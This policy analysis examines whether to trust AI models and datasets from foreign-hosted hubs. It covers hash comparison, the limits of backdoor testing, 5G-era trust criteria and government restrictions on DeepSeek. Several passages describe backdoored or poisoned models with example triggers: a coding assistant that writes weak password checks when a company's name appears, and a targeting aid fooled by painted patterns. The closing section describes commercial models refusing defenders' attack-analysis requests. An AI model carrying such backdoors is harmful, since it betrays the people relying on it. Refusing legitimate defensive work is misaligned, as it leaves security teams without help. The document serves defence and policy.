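Retraining a model from its original data removes the need to trust either the host's copy or the publisher's weights. But it is the least practical check for a large model, because avoiding the cost of training is one of the main reasons to download one. Few publishers disclose enough data for users to retrain their models. Any poisoned documents left in the data could also make the new model as harmful as the original.

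Retraining a model probably wouldn't produce an identical file. Liu and Tsai tried to recalculate something much simpler, a set of statistics used in compression, from the same model and text. None of the 186 groups of values matched exactly. A retrained model is therefore more useful as a replacement for the download than as a check on it, because a difference between the two wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the original.

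### A government store of vetted models

Few users have the time or skill for all these checks, so Lohn proposed in 2021 that the U.S. government do some of the work. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would list the datasets, models and software libraries that critical systems use most. The government would then keep known-good versions in a separate repository, with a score for researchers' confidence in each. He suggested that NIST develop the guidelines for evaluating them.

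Lohn called vetting every component "an arduous and continuous task", because developers keep releasing new versions. He therefore wanted the government to concentrate on the most critical components, which would be easier to identify if each project kept a bill of materials. The U.S. Army has since requested information on automating such lists, and *Atlas* cites a 2024 response from Trail of Bits.

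A slow review could also leave users with old versions after a publisher had fixed a security flaw.

The repository would be a tempting target because it would supply the government's most sensitive systems, and an intruder who replaced a single file could reach many agencies at once. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that attackers have strong reasons to break into central stores of models. Users might also check downloads less carefully because they trusted the official label.

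Lohn's fallback is for the government to publish a list of hashes for critical resources, which would be cheaper and less dangerous. Users would still download from an ordinary hub and compare the file's hash with the government's list, so an attacker would have to compromise both to go unnoticed. Foreign users could check the list against their own copies, though they might reasonably doubt an American agency's judgement about which models were safe.

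The Defense Department already has a similar store for ordinary software, called Iron Bank, which provides container images that reviewers have checked and signed. Much of that review is a search for known flaws in code, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. With a store for models, agencies could confirm that they all had the same file, but reviewers would have much less basis for calling it safe.

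## Criteria for deciding whether to trust a foreign-hosted model or dataset

Because tests can't rule out a backdoor, anyone deciding whether to use a model also has to judge the companies and governments behind it. Jurisdiction determines which governments can compel the host or publisher. Relevant conduct includes how openly a company works, whether it discloses security incidents, whether outsiders can audit it and how it treats reports of flaws. Users can also check the particular file, for example by comparing its hash with that of another copy. How much these criteria matter depends on the harm a bad file could do in its intended use.

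### The case for each kind of criterion

A user can identify a host's jurisdiction before anything goes wrong, because a company's home country is usually public. The criterion also doesn't depend on the company's honesty. A well-meaning host could receive a secret order it can't refuse, and years of good behaviour wouldn't prevent a government from making its first such demand during a war. However, the criterion doesn't distinguish between companies in the same country.

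Judging companies by their conduct can distinguish between those under the same law, and it gives them a reason to improve. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in three days after cutting off the intruders and later published a timeline. Its record is mixed, though. According to Fedasiuk, the company Pillar Security reported in 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in a type of model file, with about 1.5 million such files in common use. Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security problem.

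A company's record can mislead in two ways. A host that publishes its failures may look worse than one that hides them, so the lack of a comparable disclosure from ModelScope could reflect either good security or undisclosed failures. A company that has behaved well may also stop doing so under government pressure. When an engineer at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to the people who could fix it, as a foreign user would have wanted, China's industry ministry reportedly penalised the company.

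Evidence concerns the file itself, so people can assess it without considering anyone's nationality or reputation. People in Beijing, Nairobi and Washington who calculate the hash of the same file will get the same result, even if they trust none of the same institutions.

### What a clean result leaves uncertain

How far evidence can replace the other criteria depends on how often a check would catch the problem. Suppose that the chance of tampering is p and that a check catches tampering with probability d, with no false alarms. If the check finds nothing, the remaining chance of tampering is:

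p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 100 of 10,000 files contain a backdoor, a behavioural test that catches 10 percent of backdoors would remove 10 of those files and leave 90 among the 9,990 that passed. Passing the test would therefore lower the chance that a file has a backdoor only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this test with a much more reliable check, a comparison of hashes from two independent hosts.

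| Suspicion | Before the check | Chance the check would catch it | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fairly trusted host altered the file** | 1% | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| **A distrusted host altered the file** | 10% | 99.9% | 0.011% |
| **A fairly trusted publisher planted a backdoor** | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| **A distrusted publisher planted a backdoor** | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |

Once the hashes match, both hosts pose a negligible risk, even though the user initially suspected one ten times as much as the other. Testing for backdoors barely changes the user's view of either publisher, so the user's prior beliefs still matter, and these can come only from the publisher's jurisdiction and conduct. Better detection methods would change this, but Fedasiuk is right that no certification can currently guarantee that even a medium-sized model is free of backdoors.

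Judging a file only by its host's jurisdiction can lead a company to treat identical files differently. If it rejects every file from a Chinese host, it will reject a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from ModelScope even when the hash matches the one OpenAI published. It could then download the same file from Hugging Face and approve it.

### Criteria from the dispute over 5G

Governments worked out most of the criteria for jurisdiction and conduct while arguing about Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. The United States was pressing its allies to limit the role of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei because it feared that Beijing could use the company's equipment for spying, which Huawei denied.

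In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague to discuss 5G security. China and Huawei were absent, according to BusinessLIVE's *Security officials agree on plans for 5G* (2019). The conference's chairman issued *The Prague Proposals* (2019), a non-binding statement that named no supplier. It advised governments to consider the risk of another country influencing a supplier, taking into account how that country is governed and whether it has joined agreements on security, cybercrime or data protection. It also called for suppliers to have transparent ownership, repair flaws promptly and inform customers about the "origin and pedigree" of software. The U.S. government endorsed the proposals in a White House *Statement from the Press Secretary*.

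The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, turned these principles into a checklist in 2020 at the State Department's request. *Criteria for Security and Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services* contains ten political criteria, seven on business practices and ten on reducing risk. A supplier counts as more trustworthy if its home country has competitive elections, independent courts and a security partnership with the buyer's government. It counts as less trustworthy if national law requires it to cooperate with the government and it can't challenge the government's demands in court. Outside testing is secondary, as one way to reduce the risk when a buyer decides to make limited use of a supplier that has failed the other criteria.

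The European Union's approach depended more on where an operator would install the equipment. The NIS Cooperation Group, a body of national cybersecurity authorities, published the EU's 5G toolbox as *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020). The group recommended assessing each supplier's links to a foreign government, the quality of its products and its ability to keep supplying them. Governments were to restrict high-risk suppliers or exclude them from "key assets" such as the core of the network. They were also to limit all suppliers' remote access and make sure that operators didn't depend on one company.

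The 5G toolbox named no companies, but the European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023) concluded that Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE, posed "materially higher risks" than other 5G suppliers. The Commission cited national assessments, the likelihood of government interference without adequate legal limits, and the companies' large presence in European networks, but no backdoor in their equipment. The NIS Cooperation Group's broader *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (February 2026) covers free and open-source software as well as hardware. Like the 5G toolbox, it isn't binding.

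Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce can block or set conditions on transactions involving information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from countries the government has designated as foreign adversaries, including China. The technology can include AI, and an import can be an electronic transmission. The rule lists factors for the Secretary to weigh, including the adversary's control over the supplier, the past statements and actions of everyone involved, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether other measures could reduce the risk.

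### Which criteria fit a downloaded file

Network equipment needs maintenance and updates for years, during which its maker may be able to access it remotely. A model that runs offline needs no further contact with its maker. The publisher can't change the user's copy after uploading the original, and the host can't change it after the download finishes. A new intelligence law in the publisher's or host's country would not affect that copy. But a backdoor already in the weights would remain, and an attacker could trigger it years later.

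The table considers the main telecoms criteria for a file that the user keeps and runs offline.

| Criterion | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **A foreign government can compel the supplier** | Partly | It matters for the publisher until the upload and for the host until the download |
| **The supplier can challenge demands in court** | Partly | It matters during the same period |
| **The two countries have security or data protection agreements** | Slightly | The model sends no data home, though the host has a record of the download |
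| **The supplier has transparent ownership and funding** | Yes | It helps the user identify who could have influenced training |
| **Subsidies and prices are fair** | Hardly | They affect competition and dependence, not what is in the file |
| **The supplier can keep supplying the product** | Slightly | The user keeps the file but may need later versions |
| **The supplier repairs flaws promptly** | Partly | The user has to fetch a corrected version |
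| **Operators limit the supplier's remote access** | No | An offline model gives the supplier none |
| **Customers know the origin of components** | Yes | The base model and training data may contain hidden behaviour |
| **Outside experts have tested the product** | Partly | They can find weaknesses but may miss a backdoor |
| **The tested product is the one delivered** | Yes, and more easily | A hash can confirm it |
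| **Restrictions depend on how sensitive the use is** | Yes | The harm still depends on what the model controls |

With telecoms equipment, it was hard to confirm that the delivered product was the one tested, and CSIS envisaged that the buyer's government or an outside body would certify this. With a model file, a user can do most of this check by comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files. Origin is harder to establish for a model than it was for equipment, because a model made in Seoul may owe most of its behaviour to training done in China, and few publishers say what data they used.

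Most of these answers change if the user's software fetches the latest version whenever it starts. The user then has a continuing relationship with both publisher and host, much as a network operator has with its supplier. The U.S. Department of Commerce's rule includes among its factors whether a transaction poses a "discrete or persistent threat", and the same distinction applies here. Automatic updates give the host a new opportunity to tamper with the files at each update, while pinning a version limits that opportunity to a single download.

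The same applies to the client library, which needs regular security fixes. Someone who downloads one model from ModelScope and never updates the model may still be running ModelScope's library, so the telecoms criteria apply to the library almost in full.

### What happens if the model is wrong

The consequences of a failure depend on what people use the system for, what it can reach and whether they could reverse an error. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020), an early policy paper on the subject, recommends that systems using machine learning have fail-safes, so that a compromised part would not bring down everything else. It also calls for more traceability and a catalogue of criteria for companies that provide machine learning services. Fail-safes are especially valuable against backdoors because they can limit the damage even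 if nobody has detected the backdoor.

| | What it can reach | Can people reverse an error? | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research prototype** | Test data on an isolated computer | Yes, by deleting it | A matching hash |
| **Coding assistant on a company network** | Source code, perhaps passwords and the ability to run commands | Often, if someone notices before release | A matching hash, a pinned version, restricted access and review of its code |
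| **Military targeting aid** | Decisions about whom or what to attack | Not after a strike | A publisher and data sources the military can vet, plus independent checks on every target |

A researcher comparing how well several models summarise public documents can reasonably use a model from a publisher she doesn't trust, because a backdoor would probably do no more than spoil the experiment. Her decision covers only that experiment, so her colleagues would have to reconsider if they later connected the model to customers' records.

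A coding assistant can do harm even if its publisher never contacts it. It might write a weak password check when its input contains a certain company's name, and an attacker could exploit the weakness after the company releases its product. The company can reduce the risk by having people or other tools review the code, and by not giving the assistant passwords or permission to publish software. But reviewers won't catch everything, and a leaked secret can't be taken back. A defence contractor therefore has more reason than a bakery to consider the publisher's jurisdiction, because its code and secrets are more sensitive.

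A rival state has both a motive to plant a backdoor in a military model and a way to trigger it. It could paint a pattern on its own vehicles so that a targeting aid ignored them, or on civilian vehicles so that the aid marked them as hostile, much as a sticker on a stop sign triggered the backdoor in *BadNets*. A military therefore has good reason to reject a rival's model for targeting even if it passes every test. A model from its own country would still need testing, because the developer could have trained it on poisoned data.

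Having a human approve each strike helps only if that person has other information and enough time to use it. If the model is wrong, an officer who sees only its recommendation would be approving the error.

### Four downloads compared

The table applies the same criteria to Alibaba's Qwen weights from two hosts, a dataset from India's AIKosh, and an American model on Hugging Face. An American organisation is judging Qwen and the Indian dataset, and a Chinese or European ministry is judging the American model. The last three rows are judgements, and a more cautious buyer could reasonably demand more.

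| | Qwen from ModelScope | Qwen from Hugging Face | Dataset from AIKosh | U.S. model from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can compel the publisher** | China | China | India, if the publisher is Indian | United States |
| **Who can compel the host** | China | United States | India, whose government runs the hub | United States |
| **Host's conduct** | No documented scanning | Documented scanning and a public account of its 2026 break-in | Little public evidence | Documented scanning and a public account of its 2026 break-in |
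| **Is the copy genuine?** | Compare it with Hugging Face's | Compare it with ModelScope's | Hard to check if there is no other copy | Compare it with a separate copy |
| **Did the publisher plant anything?** | Tests could miss it | Tests could miss it | Reviewers can read examples but could miss a few bad ones | Tests could miss it |
| **Research prototype** | Yes, if the hashes match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
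| **Coding assistant** | With limits, if the hashes match | With limits | For training, after a review of its sources | With limits |
| **Military targeting aid** | No | No | Only if the military can confirm where the data came from | China: no. Europe: only with its own checks and a replacement ready |

If the hashes match, the two Qwen downloads are the same Alibaba-trained model in identical files, so the verdict on both is the same. The American company would gain nothing by replacing its ModelScope copy with one from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is still the better choice for a user who won't compare hashes or who wants automatic updates, because its scanning offers some protection against malicious uploads.

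Moving Qwen to an American host doesn't make its publisher more trustworthy, so neither the American-hosted copy nor the foreign-hosted one is trustworthy enough for military targeting. For less sensitive work, governments can reasonably decide differently. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen as its foundation, according to Fedasiuk.

India's competitive elections and security cooperation with the United States count in AIKosh's favour under the CSIS criteria. But the same criteria treat state ownership as a reason for less trust, and the Indian government, which runs the hub, could change its files without a legal order. If a dataset exists nowhere else, users can't check whether anyone has altered it. A reviewer who read only a sample could also miss a few hundred poisoned documents. An American company may therefore need to check a dataset from a friendly government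 more carefully than a Qwen file whose hash matches on two hubs.

A Chinese ministry considering the American model can make the same argument that American officials make about Qwen. The publisher is subject to the law of a rival that has secretly exploited technology suppliers before, and no test can prove that the weights are clean. With an independent copy, the ministry could rule out tampering by Hugging Face, but it would still have to trust the American developer. Refusing to use the model for targeting would be as reasonable as an American refusal to use Qwen.

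A European ministry would start with less suspicion of an American model, since most EU countries are military allies of the United States and American companies can challenge government demands in court, but the model would still be foreign. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists criteria from a draft EU law for identifying countries that raise cybersecurity concerns, including rules on early reporting of software flaws, a lack of legal remedies, and attacks that the state supports or tolerates. The United States doesn't fit the first, but it carries out cyberattacks and gives foreigners abroad little protection from surveillance. The ministry would also want a replacement ready in case sanctions or a political dispute cut off later versions.

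Whether to trust the publisher depends partly on who is asking, while the hash comparison gives the same result for everyone. This would be a weakness in a universal ranking of companies by trustworthiness, but buyers mostly need to know whether a particular government would want to harm them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's rule can cover technology that a company under Chinese jurisdiction either developed or supplied. It could therefore apply to both Qwen on Hugging Face and gpt-oss-20b on ModelScope. That scope makes sense for deciding which transactions to examine, but reviewers who ignored a matching hash would treat an intact American model as a Chinese security risk.

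### The charge of protectionism

Critics object that origin tests let governments exclude foreign competitors on the pretext of security. The recent European debate is mostly about the draft Cybersecurity Act 2. It would let the European Commission designate countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers they control as high-risk (Jones Day, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026).

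CMS's *Building on shaky foundations*, a law firm's critique of the draft, calls the criteria for designating a country "expressly geopolitical". Chambers' *Quo vadis CSA2* similarly argues that a supplier would become high-risk because of its country of origin, not a technical flaw in its products. The Irish law firm Philip Lee argues that excluding suppliers on non-technical grounds, without a required standard of evidence or an independent review, is hard to reconcile with World Trade Organization rules. Those rules require governments not to discriminate and to show that a restriction is necessary. *Fixing certification, supply chains and critical entities* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, also asks for evidence-based designations with clear criteria and thresholds. These critics have clients or members who could lose business under the proposal, but that doesn't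 make their arguments wrong.

The telecoms criteria give the objection some support. CSIS counts subsidies and unusually low prices against a supplier, although a low price doesn't make a backdoor more likely. A government could use such a criterion to protect its own industry. American officials have added to this suspicion by presenting security tests of Chinese models as a reason to buy American ones.

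The European Commission says in its *Cybersecurity package questions & answers* that supply-chain security now covers the risks of supplier dependence and foreign interference as well as a product's technical security. It describes its framework as proportionate and risk-based.

Because backdoors in AI models are hard to find, governments have a stronger case for excluding a model without proof than they do for most products. If they had to prove that a model contained a backdoor before excluding it, the best-hidden backdoors would get through. Governments can fairly rely on other evidence, such as a country's laws, its record of attacks and a supplier's ability to refuse demands. This argument doesn't justify excluding a foreign host after an independent comparison has shown that its copy is genuine, because the comparison is good evidence.

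How a government applies the criteria can also show whether security is the real aim. The EU's 5G toolbox is fairly easy to defend because it reserves exclusions for the most sensitive parts of a network. The American rule leaves more room for abuse. The Commerce Department said in the Federal Register (2024) that the Secretary doesn't have to choose the least restrictive response to a risk, partly because people could disagree about which response that was. It also declined to create a formal appeals process. Companies get 30 days to respond to an initial decision and can ask for 30 more, and the Secretary can reconsider a final decision if circumstances change.

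Fedasiuk, who favours action against the risks of Chinese models, warns the United States against copying China's protectionism. He thinks a complete ban would be unenforceable, since dozens of mirrors and other sites offer DeepSeek and Qwen, and could also cover thousands of models that unconnected developers have built on them. He instead wants the Commerce Department to set minimum scores on standard safety tests for every model that American cloud companies distribute. The same standard would apply to American and Chinese models, which largely answers the complaint about judging models by their origin. But he expects it to exclude many Chinese models, so critics could still accuse the government of choosing the tests to get that result. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could also pass, because the tests he suggests measure misuse.

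## What governments have required, and with what effect

By December 2026 several governments had restricted Chinese AI, mostly on government computers, and most of the rules named a single developer, DeepSeek. A ban on an app or online service stops people from sending their questions to DeepSeek's servers. A ban based on a model's origin also covers weights that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, but neither kind of ban affects where people download models from.

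| Rule | Status | What it restricts | Does it reach weights run locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U.S. defence act, section 1532** | Law since December 2025 | Origin: AI from DeepSeek and its parent company | Yes, in the Defense Department and its contractors' work |
| **U.S. civilian order on DeepSeek** | In force since July 2026 | Origin: DeepSeek's products and others built with them | Apparently yes, on civilian agencies' systems |
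| **U.S. state bans** | In force | Mainly the app and online service, on state devices | Depends on each state's wording |
| **Australia** | In force since February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services, on government systems | Probably, as "products" |
| **Taiwan** | In force since February 2025 | Use of DeepSeek in public bodies | Unclear |
| **South Korea** | Began in February 2025 | The online service in some ministries, and for a time new downloads of the app | No |
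| **Czech Republic** | In force since July 2025 | DeepSeek's apps and online services, in the state administration | No |
| **EU Cybersecurity Act revision** | Draft | Origin: suppliers tied to designated countries, in critical sectors | Possibly |
| **China's generative AI rules** | In force since August 2023 | AI services offered to the public | Only if the weights run such a service |

### U.S. defence and intelligence agencies

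The U.S. defence authorisation act for 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order DeepSeek's AI removed from the department's systems, and it forbids contractors to use that AI in their work for the department. The ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from any company that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20 percent of. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which reproduces the text, doesn't mention the platforms that host models, so installing DeepSeek-R1 on a department computer would break the rule whether the file came from Hugging Face or ModelScope.

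Section 1532 is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as prohibiting AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The statute requires the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against other companies from those countries, and only for AI that he decides is a national security risk. If he issues the guidance, the wider ban would also cover contractors. There appears to be no public sign that he has issued it. A Defense Department office could therefore still run Alibaba's Qwen or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without breaking section 1532, although other security rules might prevent it.

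The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations or "mission critical functions". The department could therefore still study DeepSeek's models to find out whether they contain anything harmful. Section 6604 of the same act removes DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. The law firm Freshfields compares these provisions with the 2019 defence act's ban on Huawei equipment, and notes that they cover both defence and intelligence contractors.

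Congress had not passed the 2027 defense authorization act by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the combined text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, expected it to include three measures on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those measures wouldn't change which models Americans can download. It was not yet public whether the final text would also widen the ban on Chinese models.

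### The civilian order on DeepSeek

A separate order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covers civilian agencies. It is based on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, which grew out of a directive against the Russian security company Kaspersky. Under that law, a council drawn from several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action. The council doesn't publish its recommendation, but the supplier gets 30 days to reply and can later appeal to a federal court. The Commerce Department's technology rule has no such appeal. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the first order under the law, which the intelligence agencies issued against a Swiss company in September 2025. The government can therefore use this power against suppliers from friendly countries too.

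The DeepSeek order took effect on July 24, 2026, but DHS didn't publish it until October 20, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to June 26. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase presumably covers a coding tool that runs a modified DeepSeek model, and it might also cover a model that an American company trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

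Parallel orders for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies define the banned products more narrowly, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). As written, the broadest order therefore covers the less sensitive systems. Section 1532 may cover much of what the narrower orders leave out, because a defence contractor whose coding tool runs a modified DeepSeek model is arguably still using AI that DeepSeek developed.

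Contractors have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in civilian government work, and report anything they find within three business days. This could be difficult because a supplier may not know which model is inside a product it bought. Straight Arrow News reports in *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* that American disclosure laws generally require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not who built the model. An AI bill of materials would help suppliers identify the model.

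DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's online service. The department said that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal details when people open accounts, and could pass officials' questions to the Chinese government. None of this applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own isolated computer. DHS also said the models might contain malware or other flaws, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are little evidence about the weights. The order may still be sensible as a precaution, since a test can't rule out a backdoor, but that is a separate argument and would apply equally to Qwen.

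Agencies can apply for exceptions to the DHS order to remove DeepSeek products, and the secretary must review the order every year (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

The order probably changed little for federal employees, because many agencies had blocked DeepSeek long before. The Department of Agriculture began blocking it in January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to reach it by late June, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The Transportation Department at first had some trouble blocking every DeepSeek web address. Address filters don't detect DeepSeek weights downloaded from Hugging Face or built into another company's product, so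 the order could matter more for contractors than for employees.

### State bans and bills in Congress

Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee have restricted state employees' use of DeepSeek. The states adopted these rules in response to the app's sudden popularity, and the rules mainly cover government devices and networks, so a private company in Texas can still use DeepSeek. A state employee who runs the model's weights on an office computer might break some of the rules but not others, depending on whether the state's rule refers to an "application" or a "technology".

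Members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would create a register of AI systems from countries the United States treats as adversaries, keep federal agencies from using them, and give developers a way to get off the register. Because the bill applies to systems based on their country of origin, it would cover downloaded weights as well as online services, whichever hub they came from. There is no sign that it had passed by December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers of that Congress. The bill may still have a chance there, since it had sponsors from both parties.

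In their November report on Chinese models, the two House committee chairmen, both Republicans, called for wider restrictions. Their 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, include banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, setting standards for identifying a model's origin, and creating an AI bill of materials. None of this was law by December. The committees spent seven months examining three American companies that use Chinese models (Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere) and did not establish that the models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of them. This is weak evidence of safety, because a company might never notice a leak, but the case for a wider ban still rests on potential harm.

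### What came of the summer 2026 proposals

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration debated banning American companies from using Chinese models. Reports of a possible ban emerged in July, shortly after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing from one of Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. In June, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) had cited unnamed sources as saying that the government was postponing sanctions on those companies to avoid angering Beijing.

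No general ban appears to have followed. The DHS order that did follow covers only one developer and only civilian agencies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale by training on those models' answers. The warning placed no restrictions on users. It also concerned harm to American developers, and a model with copied abilities is not necessarily dangerous to the person who downloads it.

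Almost 200 American companies, among them the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged the US government not to ban access to Chinese open-weight models, according to a Politico report that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarised. They argued that a ban would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models' spread, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models.

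The companies opposing a ban have money at stake. Chinese models can cost 60 to 90 percent less to run than American ones, according to Straight Arrow News, and the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase said that switching had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Nvidia sells the chips on which many companies run open-weight models. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have warned the government about Chinese models, also have a financial interest because they compete with them. Whatever their motives, the companies opposing a ban are right that it wouldn't stop the models from spreading, since copies are already on computers all over the world.

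### DeepSeek in Asia, Australia and Europe

Other governments acted faster than Washington, most of them within weeks of the DeepSeek app's success in January 2025. In early February, Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices. Taiwan barred public agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek. Its government was worried about information being sent to China, which is a risk of the online service.

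In South Korea, the foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers that month. Separately, the data protection authority had the app withdrawn from Korean app stores after finding that DeepSeek sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The app returned after DeepSeek changed its practices. This is the clearest case of a restriction that made a developer fix a specific fault. It worked because the authority could identify the fault and check the repair, which a government that only suspected a backdoor could not do. The restrictions did not cover model weights, and Korean developers' use of Chinese base models has since grown quickly.

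The Czech cybersecurity agency distinguished most explicitly between online services and downloaded models. Its July 2025 warning covered DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, which the government then banned in the state administration. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if outsiders can examine the code and the user runs them locally, without contact with the company's servers. The exemption is consistent with the agency's concern about data reaching China, but its conditions do not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

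The European Union's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026, would instead let the Commission restrict a high-risk supplier's components in the most important systems of sectors such as energy and telecoms. If "components" included AI models, a restriction on Alibaba would cover its Qwen models, whichever site hosted them. It could also cover ModelScope's client library, which is Alibaba's own software, but probably not an American model downloaded through ModelScope. The draft names no model or hub, and member states still disagree about how much of this power the Commission should have.

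### China's limits on foreign models and on exports of its own

China restricts the AI services offered to its public more tightly than any of these governments do. The final security requirements of February 2024 kept the draft's rule that public AI services use only registered base models. No leading American model appears to be registered, so in practice a Chinese company can't openly run a public chatbot on Meta's Llama, even from weights on its own servers. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so an engineer in Shanghai can still run gpt-oss-20b at work.

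These rules apply to Chinese and foreign models alike, and an unregistered model of either kind is unusable. China's block on Hugging Face instead restricts a host, so it applies to every file on the site, including Alibaba's models. It is the only measure described here that keeps the public from a general model hub. The American approach, by contrast, leaves every hub open and restricts what officials may do with one developer's models.

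Beijing has also considered limiting foreigners' access to its most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News. It might be able to do so through its existing controls on technology exports, to which it added some kinds of AI in 2020. It appears not to have announced a decision yet. A limit would affect only new releases, because the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even if no one tampered with a file, a limit would hurt the many companies that have built products on Qwen, because they might never get the next version.

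### Rules for the hubs themselves

China comes closest to regulating hubs specifically, as its internet regulator can penalise them for unchecked users and problematic uploads. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all hosting services, which would include model-sharing sites, to accept reports of illegal content and explain removals. Both sets of rules cover what uploaders post, but neither requires a hub to prove that it delivers the file the publisher uploaded.

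Fedasiuk argued in April 2026 that no US regulation made anyone responsible for poisoned models, whether the people who poison them or the sites that distribute them. He proposed that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security use its powers under Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on threats from foreign technology, to declare model repositories part of the technology supply chain. Under his proposal, the bureau could then issue binding requirements, such as records of where each model came from and automated scanning for known signs of poisoning.

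He would add a voluntary quality mark from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, similar to the safety labels on electrical goods. Congress would meanwhile decide how liable a hub should be for harmful models, a question he compares to the long argument over whether websites should be responsible for what their users post.

The proposal usefully addresses the place where most people get their models, and Hugging Face could easily comply with part of it because it already scans uploads. The record-keeping would be much harder, since few publishers on the site name their training data. If the hub had to remove every model without proper records, it would lose most of its catalogue, including many harmless models by students and hobbyists.

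The executive order is also a poor legal basis for regulating how an American site handles American uploads, because it covers technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. Attackers in the United States can upload malicious models too. Scanning for known signs of poisoning would miss a new backdoor, and neither of Fedasiuk's examples would stop the hub itself, or an intruder on its servers, from altering a file after the scan. Requiring support for publishers' signatures and a public log would do more to address such tampering.

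Fedasiuk doubts how much rules can achieve. He expects skilled attackers to move to platforms beyond American reach. Each new requirement also makes a regulated hub less convenient, and he warns that developers may leave for others, "potentially including Chinese-hosted alternatives with no screening at all." The warning is plausible, because ModelScope's documentation mentions no automated scanning and users of some software can switch to it by changing one setting. Fedasiuk therefore aims only to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers, and to establish who is responsible when a more skilled attacker succeeds.

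He would ban companies that handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers located in adversary countries or accessible from them. This rule covers remote services, so a contractor could still run downloaded Qwen weights on its own machines. The House chairmen's ban would prevent that, because it depends on who made the model.

### GLM-5.2 as an argument against bans

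In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team used a Chinese model to investigate an intrusion by AI agents. To work out what the agents had done, the team had to show a model real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading American models through their companies' online services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in a version that Nvidia had adapted, according to the Chinese state news site ECNS. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

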